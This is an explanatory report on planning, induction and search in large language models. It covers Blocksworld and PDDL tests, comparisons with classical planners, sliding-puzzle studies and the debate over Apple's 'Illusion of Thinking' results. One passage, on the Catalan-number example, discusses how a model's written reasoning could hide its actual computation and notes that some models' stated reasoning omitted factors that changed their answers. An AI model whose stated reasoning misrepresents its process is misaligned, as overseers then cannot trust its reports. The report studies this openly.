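# Planning, induction and search in large language models, and what external storage adds

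## What planning, induction, search and external storage mean

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and people use them to write software, answer questions and carry out computer work that lasts for hours. Much of this work appears to require planning, induction and search, which artificial intelligence researchers were studying decades before language models existed. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the models have these abilities, and part of the disagreement is over whether producing a correct plan is enough to count as planning or whether it also matters how the network arrived at it. The models retain almost nothing of their own from one step to the next, so the text they write down, and the files and databases that programmers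 attach to them, may account for a good share of what they achieve.

### Planning

Planning means finding a sequence of actions, called a plan, that turns a given starting state into one that meets a goal. A planner is an algorithm that finds plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the terms this way when comparing language models with classical planners, which are hand-written search programs for formally described tasks. A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. The textbook version of the problem is deliberately simple. *Deterministic Planning*, on artint.info, assumes a single agent that can predict the consequences of its actions and fully observe its environment, with no outside events.

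The traditional example is Blocksworld, in which blocks stand in towers on a table and the agent moves one block at a time. Helmert's lecture slides, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), define it formally. A state is a list of the towers, each read from bottom to top. With three blocks, there are 13 states: six with a single tower, six with a tower of two and a block on its own, and one with all three blocks on the table. An action moves the top block of a tower onto another tower or onto the table.

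Suppose that C stands on A, that B stands alone, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Move C to the table.
2. Move B onto C.
3. Move A onto B.

This small task is not quite trivial because the goal has two parts and their order matters. If a planner puts A on B first, it must later take A off again to move B. Starting by putting B on C while C is still on A leaves A, the block it needs to move next, under both of the others. The plan above avoids both problems by clearing A first and leaving it on the table until B is on C.

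Many tests of language models use a finer-grained version with a hand that can hold one block. The actions in the prompts from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) are pick up, unstack, put down and stack, and the hand must be empty before it takes a block. In this version, the same plan has six steps.

The number of states grows quickly as blocks are added. Helmert counts 501 for five blocks and almost 59 million for ten. Even so, a simple procedure finds a plan in time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding the shortest plan is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the number of blocks grows. A test that accepts any valid plan is therefore much easier than one that requires the shortest.

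### Induction

Induction means inferring a general rule, or a prediction for new cases, from a limited set of examples. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, work with lists of numbers. Three of their pairs show why one example is rarely enough:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 76 | 76 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 10, 3, 39, 93, 93, 3, 10, 39 | 93, 39, 10, 3 |

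The top row fits "leave the list alone", "keep only the largest number" and many other rules. The middle row rules out leaving the list alone, and the bottom row rules out keeping only the largest number. The rule "list each different number once, from largest to smallest" fits all three rows. Other rules would fit too, because logic alone can't identify a single rule from a finite set of examples. In a test of induction, the model therefore usually has to give the output for a list it has not yet seen.

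### Search

Search means generating alternatives, judging them, and continuing from some while abandoning others. The textbook chapter *Searching for Solutions*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses the word only for computation inside the agent, not for a robot lifting cushions to find keys or a person querying the web. According to the chapter, search is necessary because an agent is usually given a description that lets it recognise a solution but no method for producing one.

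A task with three choices at each of ten steps has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete paths, and one with twenty steps has about 3.5 billion. The same textbook gives the general formula, the number of choices raised to the power of the number of steps, in *Direction of Search*. Good judgement shrinks the tree fast. In the ten-step task, rejecting one opening move removes 19,683 paths, and reliably rejecting one of the three choices at every step leaves only 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The textbook calls knowledge that guides a search in this way heuristic knowledge. A system with perfect heuristic knowledge would go straight to the goal without abandoning any path, so it would make little sense to call this search.

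Planning usually needs search. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines a forward planner as one that searches from the initial state towards a goal state. A regression planner searches backwards from the goal. In the three-block task, a forward planner has three legal opening moves (C to the table, C onto B, B onto C), and only C to the table begins the shortest plan.

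Yet some planning tasks can be solved with a fixed procedure. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, a 2024 analysis of step-by-step prompting in planning, spelled one out in prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4: take every tower apart, put all the blocks on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This procedure never compares alternatives. On the three-block task it produces the same three moves listed above, so the finished plan doesn't reveal whether it came from search. On a task where B is already on C and only A is out of place, however, one move is enough and the fixed procedure takes three.

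Induction also overlaps with search. Parab and colleagues describe rule induction as searching a space of hypotheses by proposing a rule, testing it against the examples, and revising it. The three rows of numbers eliminated one rule after another in this way.

### What a model keeps, and what it writes down

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to the next token. The number of layers is fixed. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Show Your Work* that the model therefore cannot give a hard problem more computation than an easy one before it produces an output. Later mathematical work has put formal limits on what a single pass can compute.

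To produce a whole answer, a program appends each new token to the text and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the network and ⊕ attaches the new token to the end. The text is the only thing that passes from one cycle to the next. In practice the software also keeps a key-value cache, a record of intermediate results for the earlier tokens, but the cache only saves time: the network could recompute all of it from the text. Levy and colleagues offer a comparison with a person whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval this person can read a whiteboard and add one word to it, and whatever the next interval needs must be on the board.

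The same holds between conversations. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that define the network. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this parametric memory. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its models as "independent and stateless", and tells developers to resend earlier messages if they want the model to take them into account. A chat service can recall last week's conversation because a program saved some text and put it back into the input.

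That input is limited to the context window, which is the text the model can read at once, including the answer it is writing. A larger window only partly fixes forgetting, because accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*.

Writing intermediate text changes what the model can do within these limits. Nye and colleagues introduced the scratchpad for this purpose, using examples such as 29 + 57. Without a scratchpad, the model has to produce 86 directly. With one, it writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 plus the carried 1 gives 8, and then the answer. The carried digit is in the text when the next forward pass begins, so the network doesn't have to store it internally. Each written token also adds a forward pass, so a scratchpad provides extra computation as well as storage, and adding one in an experiment doesn't by itself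 show which of the two caused a change in performance.

### Scratchpad, external memory and code interpreter

External storage here means anything written outside the network's weights and activations (its internal values during a pass) that the model can later read. A scratchpad is the part within the context window. A "chain of thought", in which a model writes out steps before answering, is a scratchpad. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long one. Levy and colleagues object to the word "scratchpad" because people use a scratchpad to supplement a memory they already have, while for a language model the written tokens are the only state that lasts from one pass to the next. The objection is fair, but this report keeps the term because it is well established.

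External memory lies outside the model's context window, in a file, a database or a program variable. It can be far larger than the window and can outlast the conversation. The model can use a stored note only after the note is copied back into the window, so the system needs a way to choose what to save and, later, what to fetch.

A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes, so it computes as well as stores values. Given only a file, a model searching the tree of 59,049 paths could record which branches it had tried, but it would still have to work through them itself. An interpreter would let it write a short program to check every path. If its score rose, storage would not account for the whole gain, because the model had to write a correct program and the computer did the search.

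These tools need a harness, the ordinary program around a model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists the loop, the tools, context management and guardrails among the harness's parts. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka uses "agent" only for the whole loop of model, tools, memory and feedback from the environment. So when a company reports that its agent finished a long task, the result describes the model and harness working together.

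### Success, method and credit

Claims about these abilities conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the system gets the right answer (success), whether it does so by planning, inducing or searching (method), and which part of the system is responsible for the result (credit).

A model can solve a planning or induction problem without searching or applying a rule. Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning text of Google's Gemini models on Blocksworld tasks and found that the model often unstacks every block onto the table and then builds the goal from scratch. The resulting plans may be valid, but they are weak evidence of search. For induction, *MIRAGE* (2024) concluded that models at the time rarely relied on the rule they had inferred and did better when the test case resembled an example they had seen, so a correct prediction may come from that resemblance.

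A model's own account of its steps does not establish which method it used either. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from the earlier ones needs those numbers on the page, but the list does not reveal the calculation. The program could even add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten when it reads, leaving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 on the page, and it would work just as well. The example shows only that such a private code is possible. Whether actual models use one is an empirical question, though in some experiments that Levy and colleagues review, models' stated reasoning left out factors that had changed the answer.

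It is hard to tell how much credit the model deserves for a result when the harness does more than pass text along. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the model's proposals from process control, meaning whatever decides to accept a step, check it, branch or go back. In the system that Parab and colleagues tested, the model writes 64 candidate rules in English, condenses them to eight, and writes eight Python programs for each. An interpreter runs the programs on the examples, and the harness returns failed ones to the model with the error message for up to three rounds of repair. A single task can take 257 calls to the model. The model proposes the rules and programs, but the interpreter and the loop do most of the selection. In 19.9% of trials, the final program got the unseen example right although none of the English rules had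 been judged correct. Another language model judged the rules and may have erred, and a program can implement a better rule than the sentence it came from, but it is hard to call those trials clear successes of the stated rules. Corrêa and colleagues avoided this problem by turning off all tools, so their scores measure the model working with its own scratchpad.

Different kinds of study provide evidence about success, method and credit. Tests with machine-checked answers establish success, and also credit if the testers remove the tools. They provide evidence about method only indirectly, for instance through obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a task with random strings but keeps its logic unchanged. Measurements inside the network provide evidence about method, and are most convincing when researchers make a causal intervention, changing the internal activations to see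 whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Training experiments show whether a network can acquire an ability and from what data or rewards. Mathematical proofs establish what a type of network could compute with or without storage, but not whether any trained model does so. Experiments that add or remove storage help assign credit if little else changes. In the addition study by Nye and colleagues, the models with a scratchpad had also seen the worked steps during training, so the comparison mixes the effects of storage and teaching. Reports on working agents give the most realistic evidence of success, but usually the least help in dividing the credit among the model, the harness and the people who set the task.

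## Tests of planning with machine-checked plans

In a planning test, researchers write the task in a formal language, the model returns a list of actions, and a small program checks whether those actions reach the goal. In most tests of language models, a person or another model has to judge the answers.

### The task language and the validator

Most of these tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard input language for classical planners. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file lists the types of object, the relationships that can hold between them (called predicates) and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In the version of Blocksworld with a hand, this action takes one block off another:

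```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The precondition lists the facts that must hold before the action: x is on y, nothing is on x, and the hand is empty. These are consistent with the rules that *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives for the domain. The effect lists the changes: the hand holds x, y is clear, and the three facts in the precondition are no longer true.

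A validator checks a plan by keeping a list of the facts that are true and updating it after each action. In the earlier three-block task, the goal is A on B and B on C. The list starts with C on A, A and B on the table, B and C clear, and the hand empty. If the plan starts by unstacking C from A, the validator finds the action's three preconditions on the list, deletes them, and adds that the hand holds C and that A is clear. It does the same for every later action, then checks that the goal facts are on the list. A plan that starts by picking up A fails immediately, because "A is clear" is not on the list. A plan that stops once B is on C fails even if every action was allowed, because A is not on B.

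Checking a plan takes one pass through it and involves no search, so a validator can confirm a thousand-step plan that would have been very hard to find. The most common validator is a program called VAL.

### PlanBench and the retrieval explanation

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues ran many of the early tests. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they disguised 600 Blocksworld tasks in two ways, replacing the names with misleading words in one set and with random strings in the other. GPT-3 solved none of the tasks with misleading words and one with random strings. A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions solved seven and five, respectively. The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), became the usual test. GPT-4 did only slightly better on its disguised tasks, solving 26 of 600 with misleading words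 and 12 of 600 with random strings. The tasks are small, with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps.

Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner because it never uses the meaning of a name. The group concluded that GPT-4's successes on ordinary Blocksworld probably came from pattern matching. They also noticed that GPT-4 was not consistently better on tasks with shorter solutions, which is odd if it was working towards the goal one step at a time.

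Kambhampati calls the process approximate retrieval. On this account, a model was trained on many Blocksworld plans and produces text that resembles them. It does not check preconditions, so its plan is correct only when the task is close enough to something in its training data. Performance would then collapse when the names change but the logic stays the same, which is what happened with the models of 2023.

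OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, solved 97.8% of the ordinary PlanBench tasks and 52.8% of those with misleading words, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), also from Kambhampati's group. The group then generated a new set with random strings, in case the older disguise had leaked into the training data, and o1 solved 37.3%. So o1 still depended heavily on the names, but retrieval by name could no longer fully explain its results. Even with ordinary names, its accuracy fell quickly on 110 harder tasks. It was also slow. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, an o1 model took 82 seconds on average for a disguised task, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each.

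Goebel and Zips (2025) made a broader comparison in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, giving nine models 93 tasks from five domains. The two best models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%. The classical planner Fast Downward still did better, solving all but two tasks with a limit of ten minutes each. The models did well at moving lift passengers and stacking blocks, and badly at a bartending domain with strict rules about clean glasses. Models without reasoning training also did well in the lift domain, so Goebel and Zips suspected that its solutions were in the training data. They couldn't rule this out because they had used published competition tasks.

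PlanBench has since become too easy for some models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four PlanBench task sets, two of them disguised.

A fall in the score after renaming is also harder to interpret than the early results suggested, because a model may be able to plan but lose track of what the new names mean. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tried to separate this confusion from an inability to plan. They gradually renamed the predicates of short Blocksworld tasks and measured success at each stage. Valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every predicate renamed. The model never refused a task, and the additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold. A 40% success rate is far too high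 to be explained by retrieval by name alone, but the drop shows that vocabulary matters even when the planning problem is identical.

### 360 new tasks against three classical planners

The most thorough evidence that models can now solve planning tasks comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who revised their study in May 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all. Some were much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received both PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

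The baseline planners were LAMA, which earlier studies had often used for comparison, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and up to 30 minutes per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and Scorpion Maidu, the best planner, solved 234. Gemini 3 Pro followed with 233, DecStar with 227, GPT-5 with 205 and LAMA with 204. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, solved 157. The older GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The next table gives the results by domain, including those for the obfuscated (randomly renamed) versions.

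| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 31 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
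| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (fetching tools to tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All domains | 253 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small for a test with one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after obfuscation than before it, and Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Random names are unlikely to make a task easier, so these gains are probably luck and roughly indicate how much a score might change on a second run. The first column also mixes planners. Choosing the best of the three for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. These results suggest that the best model has caught up with the planners, but not that it has beaten them.

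Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, the same pattern of actions repeats many times. A model that can reproduce the pattern doesn't need to search for each plan, as a planner does. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the task impossible. Gemini solved 15 of those tasks and the best planner solved 22. These results suggest that models are strongest where they can follow a fixed procedure and weaker where they have to compare alternatives. Miconic is an exception, because the procedure for operating a lift is obvious and all three planners solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini failed nine. Some Miconic tasks have hundreds of passengers, so Gemini may have found the right procedure but made a mistake somewhere in a very long plan.

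Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks before obfuscation and 231 after, a drop of 5.7%. The drop was 25.9% for GPT-5 and 40.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, which suggests that it used the extra reasoning to make up for the missing names.

In its reasoning, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the disguised domain from its structure alone. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Disguising the domains lowered its total by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its scores had depended mainly on memories of the domain, they should have fallen much more in the four it didn't recognise.

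The comparison depends on the reasoning text showing whether the model recognised a domain. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, note that Google's public interface provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the model may have recognised a domain without the summary showing it. Even so, retrieval by name can't explain how Gemini solved 231 tasks that had no meaningful names. A weaker version of Kambhampati's account is still possible, in which models have learned general methods for broad classes of problem, such as deliveries, and apply them whatever the objects are called. But a person who applies a learned method for deliveries to a new map is planning in the ordinary sense, so this version largely amounts to saying that models can plan.

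The language models need far more computing resources to get these results. The planners often needed only seconds on a single core, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use several orders of magnitude more energy. A classical planner is still the sensible choice in most domains for anyone who already has a task in PDDL.

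### The sliding puzzles

Schepanowski and Ling had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025). They used the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty cell. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell, and the goal is to put the numbers in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions and none needs more than 31 moves, so an ordinary search program can easily solve any of them. They tested four models without tools on 50 random positions.

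In the main condition, the model wrote out the whole solution at once. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles when the prompt included worked examples of a search guided by each tile's distance from its correct place. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle in its best condition. Most of its failures came from illegal moves, which means it had lost track of the board. Schepanowski and Ling then let the models try failed puzzles up to three more times, continuing from the last legal position. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when it was given an explanation of the error and, as a hint, the length of the shortest solution.

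A final condition removed the problem of illegal moves. A program showed the model the board, the legal moves and its previous move, and asked for one move. The program made that move and asked again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs. GPT-5-mini usually avoided repeating positions, but on average it made about 47 moves and brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places. Schepanowski and Ling concluded that the models plan badly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal.

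### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models doesn't explain the conflict, because both studies tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 57% of the competition tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 45%.

The search examples raised GPT-5-Thinking's score from about 8% with plain instructions to 30%, but lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared six prompting strategies and three agent designs across four models, in 1,800 runs with formally checked plans. It found little evidence that prompts or agent designs give a system the ability to plan. A better prompt seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

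The reasoning budget is harder to rule out. Schepanowski and Ling allowed 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes for each answer, close to the limit that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached on the obfuscated competition tasks. But a model doesn't have to use its full budget, and a request for a single number may prompt much less reasoning than a request for a full solution. Neither study varied only the budget.

On the same 50 puzzles, GPT-5-Thinking solved up to 30% when it wrote whole solutions and none when it chose one move at a time. Each call starts without any memory of the previous one, so a plan made on the first move is lost by the second. Of its earlier moves, the model saw only the last, and the program ended the run if any earlier position came back. The model could follow the prompt's instruction not to undo its last move, but it could not detect longer loops. The shortest of these takes 12 moves,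 with the gap circling the same four cells three times.

Schepanowski and Ling still have a point, because a model that solved the puzzle afresh on every call and returned the first move of its solution would need no memory. GPT-5-Thinking could solve some of these puzzles in full, so it evidently wasn't doing this when asked for the single best move. The zero is good evidence that these models judged isolated moves badly, but poor evidence that they could not produce plans, since they did produce some when asked.

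The kind of task probably matters too. In Childsnack, a sandwich stays served once served, whereas in a sliding puzzle, placing one tile often disturbs others already in place, and an early error spoils everything after it. Sokoban is the competition domain with the most similar difficulty, and GPT-5 solved a third of its tasks, close to its best first-attempt score on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this pattern less well, since it solved 11 of 45 Sokoban tasks but almost none of the puzzles. The illegal moves also match an earlier result. *ACPBench Hard*, a set of questions about the individual steps of planning, found that even the largest models it tested were poor at identifying which actions were possible in a given state.

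### Newer models on larger puzzles

Ling has since returned to the sliding puzzle with newer models and a larger, four-by-four board. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) asked seven models for the shortest complete solution in one answer, without tools or feedback. Some boards had up to three blocked cells. The main set had 320 boards whose shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and a second set had 80 boards that needed 50 or 60. Each model tried every board three times.

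| Model | Solved, 10–40 moves | Solved with the fewest possible moves | Average extra moves when solved | Solved, 50–60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 | 100% |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 | 10.0% |
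| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 | 11.7% |

*The third and fourth columns refer to the 10–40 move boards.*

The three strongest models made no illegal moves and always reached the goal. The other four failed differently from the models of 2025. They could mostly keep track of which moves were legal, but could not reliably reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote only 16 plans with an illegal move and 142 that followed every rule but did not end at the goal.

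Much of the 2025 failure therefore seems to have been specific to that year's models, but the new test differs from the earlier one. Cheng and Ling chose boards with a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. Random boards often require a player to move a tile away from its place first, which is what makes sliding puzzles hard. Cheng and Ling don't state how much reasoning each model was allowed. They also did not repeat the condition with one move per call, so their results don't show whether Astra would still get stuck in loops if it had to choose its moves one at a time.

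### Shortest plans

The models do much worse when the plan has to be as short as possible. Cheng and Ling asked for a shortest solution, and the best model gave one about a quarter of the time. Longer puzzles led to more extra moves. Astra used roughly 63 moves on boards that can be solved in 40, and on the longest set it used 71 more moves than necessary on average. These boards had a direct route from start to finish, so the models were evidently not just moving tiles towards their places.

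Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, make a much stronger claim for Gemini 3 Pro in Blocksworld. They built tasks in which the goal is a single tower and each of its blocks starts in a different stack. The length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and n is the number of goal blocks. Each block in the way takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down, and each goal block after the first adds two more. If seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

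According to their abstract, Gemini tracks the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision", and they report that it found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. It also found shortest plans when they rewrote the tasks as abstract operations on a graph, without blocks or towers, though it began to fail earlier. A* search, a classical method that guarantees a shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the tasks.

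Several details weaken the claim. According to the text, about 58% of tasks were solved in the set where the number of goal blocks grows, but only 21% were solved optimally. If both figures are right, well over half of the valid plans were longer than necessary, which contradicts the abstract. A* had only 60 seconds per task, a thirtieth of what Corrêa and colleagues gave their planners. In these tasks, a fixed recipe (clear the goal blocks, then stack them in order) also produces a shortest plan without any search. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each stack, which made the recipe less effective, only 10% of the plans were optimal and the valid ones were about 25–35% too long. Gemini's reasoning also grew at a steady 47 tokens per step, as one would expect from a model following a procedure, whereas a search that explored and abandoned branches would probably grow less regularly.

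Corrêa and colleagues did not test whether language models can find the shortest plans, a task where they consider classical planners to have a decisive advantage. The sliding-puzzle results do not contradict this view.

### Where the evidence is thin

Cheng and Ling's results cover several models released since Corrêa and colleagues revised their study, but only on one kind of puzzle. They don't show whether the newer models would close the gap in Rovers or Sokoban, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was well behind.

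All of these tasks also have fixed rules and no unexpected events, and the model is given full information about the situation. Corrêa and colleagues leave out tasks where actions take time or use up measured quantities such as fuel.

Their models also receive a correct formal description of the problem, which somebody has to write. Models cannot yet write these descriptions reliably. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites the Planetarium benchmark, on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the PDDL descriptions that models wrote had the right meaning, although most had correct syntax. This is an obstacle for systems that use a language model to describe a task and a classical planner to solve it, because the planner will solve the problem as described even if the description is wrong.

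Finally, a failed plan reveals very little about why it failed, because a validator rejects a long plan with one wrong action just as it rejects a plan that was wrong from the start. GPT-5 produced a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps but failed ten lift tasks that every planner solved.

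## Long puzzles: failure to plan or accumulated error

A long plan can fail because the model had no workable method, or because it had one and made a mistake carrying it out. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on simple puzzles once the puzzles are large enough. The debate that followed was largely about which of these had happened.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

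In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides by sliding into the one empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour, and they can't move backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle was a version of Blocksworld.

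| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | roughly proportional to n | about 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocksworld, n blocks | roughly proportional to n | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

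They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. They also tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning text grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most runs were well below the token limit. This shortening was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not learned to solve problems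 in a general way.

### Output length and impossible crossings

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. According to its notes, Lawsen supplied the idea, ran the experiments and spotted the main error in the River Crossing tests, while the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. An early version gave the allowance as five tokens per move, but its formulas used ten. The corrected version still lists Apple's paper under the identifier of the DeepSeek-R1 paper. The objections are worth considering anyway, since most can be checked independently.

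At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens have room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. The objection that long solutions don't fit in the answer therefore doesn't explain the collapse at about eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only some 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and argues instead that models choose to stop early, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short.

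Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised paper, but replied that models make their first wrong move long before the end of the solution. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list of moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the full solution is too long to output. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, in ten attempts per size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and often moved disks back and forth legally without making progress toward the solution. Output length therefore can't explain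 most of the collapse.

The objection about River Crossing is correct. A boat that holds three people can take at most five pairs across, and the original study scored models on larger groups, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, including on puzzles that have a solution.

Not every model of the time failed in this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable cases, and it easily handled the small puzzles that use a two-person boat. It also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 moves but no difficult choices. One pair can stay with the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time, making 99 trips out and 98 back. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are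 far shorter but there are very few of them.

### Writing a program and following one

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others usually wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen notes that there were too few trials for reliable statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues come closest to a reply when they discuss tools. They say that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so allowing tools would not show whether a model can understand a problem and carry out its steps. That is a fair reason to exclude tools. But a model that can write the program evidently knows a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, even if it only remembered it, so the lack of a plan can't explain its failed move lists.

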